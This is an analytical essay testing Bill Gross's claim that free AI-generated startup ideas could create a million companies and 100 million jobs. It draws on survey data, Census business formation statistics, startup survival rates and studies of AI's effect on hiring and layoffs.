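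IdeaMarket offered founders funding as well as ideas. Investors put money behind a proposal, teams submitted competing plans for building it, and the winning team got the investment. The Los Angeles Business Journal counted 17 ideas at the launch, so the $2.5 million fund averaged about $147,000 per idea. The ideas included Trashnado, an app for summoning a garbage collector. Another was a belt that charged a phone, according to socalTECH's *Bill Gross Backs Startup Idea Marketplace IdeaMarket* (2014).

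Gross told Griffith that changes in a startup's direction might dilute even the 5% stake for the person who supplied the idea. Startups often change direction several times before they find something that works.

The 47 submissions from which Gross picked four came from IdeaDay, an event he held earlier that year. He had invited 150 entrepreneurs to pitch him plans for ten of his own ideas, which he had chosen from a list of hundreds. Four teams could take up at most four ideas, so at least six of the ten went unused. IdeaDay was small, and Gross may have stopped at four teams because he couldn't support more, but a shortage of ideas didn't limit the number.

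The clearest sign of a company coming out of IdeaMarket is Foundbite, an app for sharing photos with recorded sound. Its developer, James Mundy, asked on IdeaMarket's Product Hunt launch page how to enter, because one of the challenges resembled something his team was already working on. In a later forum post, *Foundbite received investment and redesign recently*, Foundbite's developer announced an investment from Gross and Idealab. Foundbite released an iPhone app in July 2016, and IdeaMarket seems to have left little trace after that.

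Foundbite's developers already had an idea when they received investment, possibly through IdeaMarket. They had built a working app and run it as a side project for about a year, and the money let them expand it.

Gross had used the name before, for a database company that collapsed in the late 1990s. "I was so far ahead of my time it was silly," he told Griffith about that company. He could say the same of the 2014 version, since founders then had to pay programmers for work that AI can now do cheaply. He may be right, but the founder of almost any failed company could blame its timing.

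### How much a better idea is worth

Laura Kornish of the University of Colorado and Karl Ulrich of Wharton avoided the hindsight problem by having people judge ideas without knowing how well the products had sold. For their paper, *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, they studied Quirky, a company that received more than 100 ideas a week from the public and developed the best ones into household products. They went back to the original descriptions of 160 of those products.

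A panel of consumers rated how likely they would be to buy each Quirky product, and a panel of experts predicted how many units it would sell. No one on either panel already knew the products. Bettencourt (2017) reports in *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* that a consumer rating one standard deviation above average, better than about five in six of the other ideas, was associated with 51% higher sales. If that rate holds across the whole range, an idea rated two standard deviations above average would sell about five times as much as one rated two below.

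Consumers predicted sales better than the experts, and samples of 20 people were enough for reliable predictions. A founder with a shortlist of five ideas from Idealab.ai could therefore learn something useful by showing all of them to 20 likely customers.

The study doesn't show that ideas matter more than founders. Quirky developed all 160 products and sold them through its own store, so execution probably varied much less than it would among 160 separate startups, leaving more of the difference in results to the ideas. Kornish and Ulrich also found that the original idea predicted consumers' desire for the finished product better than that desire predicted sales, so a product people say they want can still sell poorly.

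The company Quirky had plenty of ideas but filed for bankruptcy in 2015. *Quirky*, a Northeastern University case study, describes how the company struggled to manage its growing number of products and to sell them through retailers, who preferred a few established bestsellers.

Free ideas could persuade more people to start a business, or they could help people who are already starting one choose a better idea. Kornish and Ulrich's result supports the second possibility, which may also be the larger opportunity because so many Americans already start businesses. Pringle cited Census Bureau data showing a little over half a million new businesses in October 2026, although the Bureau's monthly series counts business applications, not operating firms. If Idealab.ai led even one in 100 of those applicants to a better idea, it would affect about 5,000 applicants a month.

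### What people say is stopping them

The poll behind Pringle's claim that most Americans want to run their own companies asked whether they would prefer to be their own boss, which is slightly different. In Gallup's *Desire to Be Own Boss Widely Held in U.S*, 62% of adults said they would, while 35% would prefer to work for someone else. Only 52% of the first group, or about a third of all adults, would accept at least a fair amount of financial risk to do it. Some of that third may want control over their hours more than they want a company.

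Gallup's *Limited Access to Capital Remains Top Barrier to Entrepreneurship* (2025) comes closest to answering the question directly. In autumn 2024, Gallup surveyed 11,891 working Americans and asked those without a business why they hadn't started one. Of these, 34% said they had no specific idea. More mentioned a lack of money, the risk, a lack of confidence or not knowing how to start.

The table compares this with the Shopify-Gallup poll on being one's own boss and with an older Gallup poll. Badal and Ott's *Many Potential Entrepreneurs Aren't Taking the Plunge* covers the older poll, focusing on the quarter of Americans who had considered owning a business and decided against it. Gallup happened to interview them in the ten days before IdeaMarket opened.

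| Who answered | Money | Risk | Know-how | No idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers without a business, 2024 | 45% lack capital | 43% | 36% don't know how to start | 34% |
| People seriously considering a business | 60% lack funding | 50% fear for their own finances | 33% need to learn more | No figure |
| People who decided against a business, 2014 | 68% lack savings | 66% worry about the odds | 49% have an idea but don't know where to start | No figure |

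The most common reason in the 2014 poll was the security of a steady income, at 84%. Having an idea doesn't replace that income while a founder looks for customers. The people who had an idea but didn't know where to start might benefit more from the step-by-step guide Gross is planning than from his database.

People could give several reasons, so some of the 34% without an idea would be stuck even if they found one. Suppose the answers to Gallup's 2024 survey were independent of one another. Of the 34%, 55% would not lack capital, 57% of those would not be worried about risk, 61% of the rest would not lack confidence, and 64% of those would know how to start:

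0.34 × 0.55 × 0.57 × 0.61 × 0.64 ≈ 0.042

Lack of an idea would then be the main remaining obstacle for only about 4% of workers without a business. The answers are surely not independent, so the true share could be higher or lower, and some of these people like being employees. But 4% of roughly 150 million workers is six million people, so Gross could find a million founders even if most people face other obstacles, provided he reaches enough of this fairly small group.

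Most people who want an idea seem to have one already. *Wasted potential* (2021), a report by the software company Zapier, cites a Harris Poll in which 61% of Americans had thought of a business at some point and 92% of those hadn't followed through. Among about 258 million adults, those rates would mean some 145 million people with at least one unused idea, or about 120 people for every entry on Idealab.ai. Many of those ideas must be poor, and Gross's may be better on average.

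People who take a few steps toward starting a business and then give up also tend to have an idea. They make up about 6% of American adults, according to the Kauffman Foundation's *Who Doesn’t Start* (2020). Half of them reported discussing their idea with a friend, colleague or acquaintance, which was the most common step. Their most common reason for stopping was doubt that the business would survive.

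It is reasonable to doubt that a lack of ideas stops people from starting businesses. In Gallup's 2024 survey, even owners with excellent credit reported a median profit of $10,000 a year, compared with $1,000 for owners with less-than-good credit. GEM USA, the American part of an international survey of entrepreneurship, found that just over a third of entrepreneurs who had closed a business blamed a lack of profit or financing. A better idea might have brought some of them more customers, but a lack of ideas had not stopped them from starting.

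These surveys rely on what people say, and money is an easier reason to give than a lack of nerve. Only 10% of American business owners looked for outside capital in 2024, and many of the others didn't because their business could cover its own costs. In the Shopify poll, 30% of existing owners named a lack of money as one of their biggest challenges when they started, half the share among people still considering starting a business. Would-be founders may overestimate how much money they need. Or people who needed more money may never have become owners, so the survey of owners missed them.

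### When AI makes building cheaper

AI can reduce some of these obstacles without supplying ideas. Mateusz Mucha's company, Omni Calculator, had wanted a mobile app for years but could never justify taking developers off other work for months. In *That Business Idea You Couldn’t Justify Years Ago Is Worth Revisiting*, Mucha (2026) describes building the first version in under a month with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, after more than ten years without writing code.

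The idea for the app had been there all along, and only the cost changed. Mucha suggests asking whether a shelved project would have gone ahead at half the price. Only projects that pass this test are worth another look, because cheaper software won't save the others. Visitors to Idealab.ai could usefully ask the same question, since many will arrive with an old idea of their own.

Once the app was working, Mucha had help from the company's developers, who found and fixed security holes that the AI had introduced. A first-time founder working alone might not have noticed the holes until a customer's data leaked.

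AI also saves founders the most money in software. A repair contractor still has to buy a truck and insurance, so for founders like that, a shortage of money is almost as serious as it was in 2014.

### Teaching founders to test an idea

Arnaldo Camuffo of Bocconi University and three co-authors tested whether founders can learn to make better decisions. Their randomized trial, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), followed 116 Italian startups for about a year. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market. The researchers also taught one group to state why an idea should succeed, predict what customers would do if that were true, and test that prediction rigorously, as a scientist would.

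Before buying a truck, a founder considering the 48-hour pothole contractor idea could predict that at least three cities out of ten will pay for a trial repair, and decide to drop the idea if fewer do. Without a number fixed beforehand, the founder could easily count one friendly phone call as success.

The founders who learned this method performed better than the others and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but no more likely to give up on their startup in the early stages. In 2024 Camuffo and a larger team published the combined results of four trials with 759 firms. Here the training did make founders more likely to abandon an idea altogether. Trained founders who continued tended to make a few big changes, while untrained founders more often made none or kept changing course.

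These trials give Gross a better argument than the surveys do. A founder who tests ideas properly will discard many of them and need a new one each time. Idealab.ai can generate 100 ideas similar to a failed plan in one visit, which could save a careful founder weeks of searching, though it is of little use to someone who never tests anything.

### AI advice for Kenyan businesses

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when business owners have many suggestions to choose from. In a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, they randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that answered questions about running their business.

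On average, the researchers couldn't detect any effect on revenue or profit. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who had been doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than they would have without it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The researchers are more confident about the gap between the two groups than about the size of the gain.

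The strong and weak owners chose to act on different advice, even though they didn't seem to ask different questions or receive different advice. Looking back at the trial, the Harvard Business School AI Institute asks whether someone who gets five ideas from AI and picks the wrong one is better off than with no AI at all. The weaker owners in Kenya seem to have been no better off with AI.

All of these people already had a business, so the trial can't show whether AI advice would help someone start one. The assistant also ran on GPT-4, which is about three years older than the models that made Gross's project possible. A current model would probably give better advice and could ask more about a shop's finances before recommending anything. It would still have to help owners choose, because the weaker owners chose badly.

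## How many jobs do new businesses create?

If Gross's million companies hired like ordinary American startups, they would employ about four million people in their first year. His goal of 100 million jobs requires an average of 100 employees per company, about 25 times as many as a new American employer business has.

The average of four comes from official figures. Fairlie's *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (2026) gives 5.3 first-year jobs at new employer businesses per 1,000 Americans in 2025, or 1.8 million jobs in a population of about 342 million. *Business Dynamics and Investment*, from NCSES, the US government's centre for science statistics, lists 508,777 new employer firms in 2023. Dividing the jobs by the firms gives 3.6 employees each.

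Those two numbers come from different years and agencies, so a second estimate is useful. Grimoldby (2026), in *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*, reports that 11% of the 9.3 million private workplaces in the United States were less than a year old in March 2025, and that they employed 3% of private-sector workers. There were about 135 million such workers, so each new workplace had about four on average. Some of these workplaces were new branches of old companies rather than startups.

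The average number of employees at a new business varies by industry, but not nearly enough to support Gross's claim. *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic* (Decker and Haltiwanger, 2024) reports that new construction firms had an average of three or four employees, and new restaurants and hotels had around ten. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the average new workplace now employs half as many people as one did 30 years ago.

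Gross's 2014 target for IdeaMarket was ten jobs per company, which is much closer to these figures. His current goal is worldwide, and startups in other countries may be somewhat larger or smaller than American ones, but they are very unlikely to be 25 times larger.

### Following a million new firms

Many new companies close before they have time to grow. The table applies official American survival rates to a million firms that open at the same time. The last column shows how many employees each surviving firm would need for the group to provide 100 million jobs.

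| Time since opening | Share still open | Firms left | Employees needed per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100% | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 year | 77.9% | 779,000 | 128 |
| 5 years | 51.6% | 516,000 | 194 |
| 10 years | 34.7% | 347,000 | 288 |
| 23 years | 18.0% | 180,000 | 556 |

The rates are for businesses that opened at different times. Fairlie gives the one-year rate for 2025. The five-year rate, from Axios (2025), is for businesses that opened in the year ending in March 2019, and the ten-year rate, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is for businesses that were new in March 2013. All of these businesses had employees. Businesses that start without any tend to close sooner.

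The 23-year rate comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open*. The 569,419 workplaces that were new in March 1994 started with about 4.13 million jobs. By March 2017, only 102,360 were still open, with 2.32 million jobs. More than four in five workplaces had closed, but the group had lost only 44% of its jobs because the average survivor had grown to 22.7 employees.

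Gross's companies would start with about four employees each instead of seven. If they then followed the same path, their four million jobs would shrink to about 2.2 million after 23 years. Growth at the surviving companies would make up for much of the loss from closures, but the total would stay far below 100 million.

Gross needs the average company to reach 100 employees, and the 1994 group also gives an upper limit on how many new workplaces grow that large. The 2.32 million jobs remaining after 23 years would have filled about 23,200 workplaces of 100 people, or 4.1% of those that opened. The real share must have been lower, because many of the jobs were at smaller workplaces. This limit applies to single workplaces, and a company with several branches can pass 100 employees without any one branch doing so.

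Creating 100 million jobs would take 25 million new employer firms with four employees each. The United States would need 49 years to produce that many at its 2023 pace, and most of the early ones would have closed by then.

A smaller goal, replacing one million lost jobs a year, would require about 250,000 more new employer firms a year than the country gets now, an increase of roughly 50%. That would be an enormous change, but far less than Gross's goal requires.

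### Applications are not business starts

Americans file more than half a million business applications a month, but not every application becomes a company. Journalists sometimes call the applications new businesses, which can make it look as if the country already creates a million companies every two months. Pringle, for example, wrote that "business starts" had peaked at more than 550,000 a month earlier in 2026.

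A business application is only a request for a tax number. A business needs one before it can pay wages, but people also request one to form a partnership or corporation, or to open a business bank account. Some applicants work alone, and others never start trading.

The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) lists 534,947 business applications for September. The Bureau projected that 29,022 of them, or about one in 18, would become businesses with a payroll within four quarters.

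The share was similar earlier in the year, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) and its *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) for June.

| Month in 2026 | Applications | Projected employers within a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 496,443 | 28,994 | 5.8% |
| June | 531,423 | 29,741 | 5.6% |
| September | 534,947 | 29,022 | 5.4% |

Some founders take longer to hire. The Bureau projected that 41,042 of the June applications, or 7.7%, would become employers within two years. At that monthly rate, the United States would take about two years, not two months, to produce a million new employers. This is consistent with the 508,777 new employer firms counted in 2023.

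A million employer businesses already start in the country every two years. To counter AI job losses, companies started from Gross's ideas would have to be in addition to those.

The application form gives some clues about which businesses will hire. The Bureau labels an application "high-propensity" if, for example, it comes from a corporation, gives a date for the first wages or is for a restaurant. In February, 29% of applications were high-propensity, but only 8% gave a date for the first wages. The Bureau narrowed the high-propensity group in January 2026 by removing applications connected with internet sales. It also recalculated the earlier years, so comparing the new figures with those in an old news story would wrongly suggest a drop.

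The Bureau bases its projections on what earlier applicants did, and in early 2026 its records of actual payrolls stopped at the end of 2023. If founders with AI tools are less likely to hire than founders who gave the same answers on the form in 2021, the Bureau will project too many employers until newer records correct the error.

State records lead to the same confusion. Marginal Revolution's *New Business Formation is Surging–Again* (2026), a post on an economics blog, cites Registered Agents Inc's count of 2.9 million "new businesses" in the first five months of 2026. Registered Agents Inc tracks the documents people file with their state to create a company, a legal entity that may do nothing except own a rental house.

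Applications are still a useful early sign. The Richmond Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, notes that they have historically moved closely with the number of new workplaces. But the link has been weak this year. Based on the Bureau's percentages, applications rose about 1.5% between January and September while projected employers fell about 3%.

### Thirty million one-person businesses

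In November, Gross stated the goal as 30 million one-person companies in the United States, which the country has already passed. The Census Bureau counted 30,427,808 businesses without employees in 2023, up from 29,811,495 the year before, according to Morris County EDC's *Census Bureau Data Tell the Small Business Story*. They took in nearly $1.8 trillion.

That is an average of about $59,000 each, before expenses. The typical business probably takes in less, because a few large earners pull the average up. The Bureau includes any business with at least $1,000 a year in sales, or $1 in construction, so someone who sells $1,200 worth of candles a year counts as one business, as does a consultant who bills $300,000.

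Much of the recent growth comes from businesses unlike the kind Gross has in mind. The Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025) reports that taxi and limousine services alone added nearly 122,000 one-person businesses in 2023, a fifth of the national increase. Many of these owners presumably drive for apps like Uber.

Gross may mean 30 million more companies, which would give the United States about 60 million, or more than one for every three people in the labour force. Or he may mean that the existing 30 million should become very profitable, which is more interesting because it doesn't require anyone new to start a business.

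For the average one-person business to take in $150,000 a year instead of $59,000, customers would have to spend about $2.8 trillion more with such businesses. Some of that could be spending on things nobody sold before. The rest would come out of the sales of firms that have employees.

Some evidence suggests that small businesses can now grow faster. Marginal Revolution cites data from Stripe, an online payments company. Businesses that joined Stripe in 2025 were roughly 30% more likely to reach $1 million in total sales within a year than those that joined in 2023, and about three times as likely as those that joined in 2019. This is encouraging for Gross, but the share of businesses that reach $1 million may still be small. The figures also cover businesses of every size and measure sales rather than profit.

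### The comparison with China

Pringle's article gives no source for China's 30 million one-person companies except the investors who mentioned them to Gross.

The term also means something different in China, where a "one-person" company is legally a limited company with one shareholder. It can hire any number of people, so a factory with 300 workers and a single owner could qualify, whereas the American count excludes any business with employees. China also has more than 100 million registered household businesses (*getihu*), including street stalls, small shops and family restaurants. Some of these have employees too.

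The number of people in China who work for themselves could therefore be well below or far above 30 million, depending on which businesses one counts. If the investors' figure were correct and comparable, it would put the United States ahead, because China has about four times as many people. With 30 million in each country, Americans would be about four times as likely to own a one-person business.

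### Young firms and job growth

Research on employment supports one part of Gross's argument, that new firms matter more for job growth than their size suggests. *Who Creates Jobs?* (2013), by the economists John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda, showed this using records of American employers from 1976 to 2005. It found that small businesses, long believed to create most jobs, grew faster mainly because many of them were young. Among firms of the same age, small ones did not consistently grow faster than large ones.

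Young firms were also much more likely to close. As a group they created and destroyed many jobs, and the lasting gains came from a minority that survived and grew quickly.

In *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (2011), Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley found that few new business owners wanted to grow much or develop a new product. Many wanted to be their own boss or control their hours, and new owners typically went into ordinary trades and services, such as plumbing, law or shopkeeping. A plumber who has a full schedule and doesn't want to manage anyone has succeeded without creating a job for anyone else.

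This is a problem for a website that matches ideas to people's skills, interests and savings. Someone who wants independence will reasonably choose an idea that never requires employees. Gross could let visitors filter for businesses that need to hire, but he can't make them want to start that kind of business.

Business applications surged in the summer of 2020, so the years that followed are a good test of what happens when many more people than usual decide to start a business. Decker and Haltiwanger checked records that track who owns each firm and found a real increase in new employers. Some sceptics had thought the surge was only gig work, or old companies getting new tax numbers. NCSES lists 453,027 new employer firms in 2019 and 521,312 in 2022, a rise of 15%.

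Jobs at new firms grew less than the number of new firms did, because the average new firm got smaller. Decker and Haltiwanger point out that older firms shrank too, so the cause was probably the pandemic economy more than anything particular to startups. By 2023 the size of new firms seemed to be returning to its earlier trend.

The surge shows that a wave of applications can lead to new employers, as Gross hopes. At four employees each, the 68,000 extra firms in 2022 would have had about 270,000 jobs. The pandemic changed where tens of millions of people lived, worked and shopped, and a free list of ideas seems unlikely to have a larger effect.

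Older workplaces have gained a larger share of American jobs. Grimoldby reports that workplaces at least 21 years old had 49% of private-sector employment in 2015 and 57% in 2025. This happened even though more Americans were opening businesses and young workplaces became a larger share of all workplaces over the same decade.

### When new firms take work from old ones

A count of jobs at new firms overstates the benefit if some of those firms take customers from older ones. Suppose an older contractor employs 30 people to patch a city's streets. A startup that promises to fill potholes within 48 hours wins the contract and hires 20 people, and the older firm lays off its 30. Economists call the 20 new jobs gross job creation. Net job creation, which subtracts the 30 lost jobs, is minus 10.

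But if the new contractor charges less, the city can spend the savings on something else, such as a playground, which creates work for the people who build it. Consumers who save money on a cheaper product can do the same. How many of the ten lost jobs come back depends on what people do with the savings and how much labour it takes to provide what they buy.

Decker and Haltiwanger found that new workplaces nationally created roughly one million jobs a quarter, or four million a year, from the spring of 2021 to the end of 2023. The net gain can be much smaller because workplaces also close every quarter. In 2023 the net gain from openings and closings slowed, partly because closures were rising.

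The jobs that competitors cut are harder to measure than hiring, because the competitors may be in another industry or another country.

### Do firms founded with AI hire fewer people?

The most thorough study so far, *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026), finds that AI has led to more startups, with fewer employees each, and to slightly more jobs at new firms overall. It first estimates how exposed each American industry is to AI, using data on how often people asked Claude for help with particular tasks and which industries employ people to do those tasks. Software is highly exposed, for example, while mining is not.

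They then compared the more exposed half of industries with the less exposed half, before and after AI tools spread in late 2022. If the two halves had followed similar trends until then, a gap that opened afterwards would probably be due to AI. They found no sign in the monthly data on business applications that the two halves were already diverging.

| What they measured | Change in exposed industries, compared with others | Where the data came from |
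|---|---|---|
| Number of new firms | Over 20% more | A directory of US businesses |
| Employees per startup in its founding year | Nearly 25% fewer | Crunchbase and LinkedIn |
| Total employment at firms aged 0–1 | 7.4% more | Census Bureau |
| Average monthly pay at those firms | About 5% higher | Census Bureau |
| Total employment at older firms | No significant change | Census Bureau |

The first three rows probably cover different groups of firms. If one group had 20% more firms and each had 25% fewer employees, total jobs would fall by 10% (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90) instead of rising by 7.4%. For 20% more firms to have 7.4% more jobs, the average new firm would have to be only about 10% smaller. Crunchbase is a database of innovative companies, mostly in technology, and these may have cut their hiring more than new accounting firms or design studios did. The Census Bureau's figure is the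 best guide to total jobs because the Bureau counts them directly.

This supports Gross's claim, since it suggests that the increase in the number of new firms has so far more than offset their smaller size. Bena and colleagues also found that the extra firms were spread across more of the country, including places with little venture capital. They see new firms as helping to offset job losses, an effect that earlier research had neglected.

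The offset is small, though. New workplaces have about 3% of private-sector jobs. If very young firms have a similar share in the exposed industries, a 7.4% increase adds only about 0.2% to total employment there, or about 2,200 jobs in an industry with a million workers. Older firms would cancel that out by cutting one job in 440, and a study that finds "no significant change" could easily miss a cut that small.

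The comparison could also exaggerate the gain. It measures exposed industries against less exposed ones, so it would miss jobs that disappeared from both. If a new software company takes work from a business in a less exposed industry, the jobs lost there make the exposed industry look better.

Bena and colleagues also searched company blogs, job advertisements and interviews for evidence that startups used AI in their own work. Among startups with such evidence, those founded before 2022 had an average of 7.56 employees at the end of their first calendar year, and those founded after 2022 had 5.35. Other startups had four or five in both periods.

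The startups that used AI were therefore hiring fewer people than before, but still slightly more than the rest. This doesn't show that AI leads startups to hire more, because a quarter of the evidence came from job advertisements. Only companies that are hiring need to post those, so the search was more likely to find larger firms. Startups that sell AI products, which were selected by a different method, went from 4.69 employees to 3.87.

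Payroll records show a smaller change in the same direction. *Leaner Startups, More Founders* (Bowen, 2026) used data from the payroll company Gusto. Technology, media and professional service firms founded in 2024 had about 6% fewer employees after a year than those founded in 2023. The gap was 16% in the San Francisco Bay Area and about 10% in other technology hubs. There was no meaningful change outside the hubs or in other industries.

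Bowen says the data can't prove AI was the cause. Interest rates began to fall in late 2024, which should have made hiring easier, so the general economy is not an obvious explanation. But the study compares only two years, and Bay Area technology companies can change their hiring plans for many reasons. Gusto's records also leave out founders who never pay anyone, so they can't show how many people who would once have hired now work alone.

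If each new firm has 6% fewer employees, the country needs 6.4% more new firms to create the same number of startup jobs, and if each has 16% fewer, it needs 19% more. Bowen cites the large rise in business applications as a sign that this may be happening. But the relevant measure is new employers, and the Census Bureau's projections for those did not rise between January and September 2026.

All of this evidence is about companies founded by the end of 2024. Founders then had chatbots and early programming assistants, but not the agents of late 2026 that can finish a day of skilled work alone. These newer tools could lead to many more startups, much smaller ones, or both, and results from 2024 are a weak guide to which effect will be larger.

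### Medvi

The best-known example of a large business with almost no employees is Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online. Matthew Gallagher started it in 2024 with a younger brother. According to The Week's *Startups*, which summarises a New York Times report, Gallagher used AI to write the software and website, make advertisements and answer customers. With the two brothers and some contractors, Medvi had $401 million in sales in 2025 and was on track for $1.8 billion in 2026.

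The second figure was a projection, and neither figure is profit. Part of every sale pays for the drug itself, and advertising can use up much of the rest.

Medvi also depends on more workers than its two founders. Licensed professionals prescribe the drugs, pharmacies supply them and couriers deliver them. These people work for other companies or as contractors, so they don't appear in Medvi's headcount. A fair estimate of Medvi's effect on employment would include them and subtract any jobs lost at pharmacies and other online sellers that lost customers to it.

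Gallagher told the Times, "I kind of want to hire people," citing loneliness. Shopify's Tobi Lütke made the same argument against one-person companies. But a founder who hires out of loneliness needs only a few colleagues. By comparison, if Medvi had needed one employee for every $400,000 in sales, it would have had about 1,000 employees in 2025.

Very few of Gross's founders could match Medvi's 2025 sales. A million companies with sales that high would take in $401 trillion a year, more than three times the world's annual economic output.

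## Could people who lose jobs to AI move into new businesses?

Some could move into new businesses, but the people AI has hurt most so far are not the most likely to start them. The clearest losses are among people in their early twenties who never got a first job in an occupation exposed to AI. The founders of America's fastest-growing young companies were 45 on average when they started them.

### How many jobs AI has removed so far

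*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. About 52,000 new firms with four employees each would provide as many jobs, and Americans start about ten times that many businesses with employees in a year.

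Goldman also used a model to estimate AI's effect, and as of June it put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. That is more than twice the rate of announced layoffs, which suggests that much of the effect is unannounced.

The US jobs report for November was weak but provides little evidence about AI's effect on jobs. Employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, and unemployment stood at 4%. The survey's margin of error is over 100,000 jobs, so the true change could have been a modest gain. The report also doesn't give employers' reasons for cutting jobs.

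Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, keeps its own count of announced cuts. By that count, employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Cuts blamed on AI totaled 142,393 in the first 11 months of 2026, about a fifth of the 692,510 cuts of all kinds that Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, lists for the same period.

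Swings as large as the 30-fold drop between May and October more likely come from a few large companies' announcements, and from how those companies chose to explain them, than from changes in AI's ability to do office work.

### Why companies' explanations can mislead

A company that hired too many people or is losing customers may prefer to blame AI for layoffs, because that sounds better to investors. Others cut staff to pay for AI, even though no software has taken over the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that "the money for those roles" was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. Announced cuts can also be years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and plans like that can change.

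Employers tend to report a smaller effect in surveys. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Among firms that use AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms that don't. Only 9% of the AI-using firms that made cuts said AI played a major part, or about 1% of all firms that use AI.

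That percentage counts firms, not jobs, so a call-centre operator that cuts 5,000 people counts the same as a bakery that cuts one. The survey also found that 39% of firms using AI had added staff, but this may be because thriving companies are quicker to buy new software.

Layoff counts can also be too low, because they miss jobs that companies stop filling. Suppose a call centre has 1,000 agents and loses a fifth of its agents each year. If it stops replacing them, it will have 640 after two years without laying anyone off. This may have happened on a large scale, since Goldman estimated in September that American call-centre employment was 39% below its earlier trend. Layoff counts also leave out freelancers, such as an illustrator whose clients now use an image generator.

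Even when jobs exposed to AI do decline, AI isn't always the cause. The Decoder describes research showing that some of these jobs had started to weaken before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The researchers warned against treating ChatGPT's launch as a clean experiment, because the wider economy was changing at the same time.

### First jobs that never appear

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no widespread job loss. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

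The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports that young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the others. The 19% is the gap between the two groups, since 0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81. Most of that gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

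Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim to have proved that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before the new AI tools came out, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in the government's monthly household survey and didn't find it. They compared June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers because graduates' unemployment always rises when they leave college. The rate was not unusually high in summer 2026, even when it included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

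Both studies could be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but now works at a hotel reception desk isn't counted among programmers, an occupation exposed to AI, but isn't unemployed either. To make up for the loss, a new software company would have to hire that person or give them a reason to start a company of their own.

Junior hires fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires at Anthropic, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Kahn cited these figures as shares of all new hires.

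A smaller share doesn't have to mean fewer people. If a company hires 100 technical staff in one year and 300 in another, 27% of the first group and 9% of the second both equal 27 people. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes that the company tripled in size within a year and its technical hiring still grew in absolute terms.

AI seems to be part of the reason for the shift. In an April survey, around a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. By August, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Few companies use AI this heavily, so Anthropic's experience is better evidence of what could happen at other companies than of what is happening there now.

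### Who starts businesses, and who starts successful ones

*Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones, Kim and Miranda, 2020) uses US government records on 2.7 million people who founded companies that went on to hire at least one employee. The average founder was about 42 at the start, or 45 for the fastest-growing one in 1,000 companies. Founders who had already worked in their company's industry were also much more likely to succeed.

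Young people are showing more interest in starting businesses. CBS News' *College students competing in "America's Startup" contest use AI to start businesses* cites the Bank of America Institute's finding that in June 2026, applications to register new businesses grew faster in Generation Z, people now in their twenties or younger, than in any other generation. But Generation Z may have started with few applications. If applications from people in their twenties rose from 100 to 130 while those from people in their forties rose from 300 to 330, the younger group's applications would have grown three times as fast but still be far fewer. Some young founders quoted by The Week also describe their businesses as side hustles or backup plans.

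AI may now supply some of the experience that young founders lack. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), a study of company registrations in China, found that small firms and first-time founders accounted for all of the increase in new firms after new AI tools arrived. In areas with more AI skills, founders had less experience than before and started with smaller management teams. Because the finding is about registrations, it doesn't show that these companies will grow.

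Earlier AI seems to have mainly helped experts start businesses. Yan and Zhou (2026), in *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, studied American careers from 2007 to 2019, spanning the 2012 breakthrough in deep learning, the method behind today's AI. The breakthrough had almost no effect on the total number of founders. But people with research experience who were highly exposed to AI became 58% more likely to found a company in a given year, and the effect was largest for those with five to 14 years of expertise. The pattern may not hold today, because chatbots are easier to use without training than those earlier tools were.

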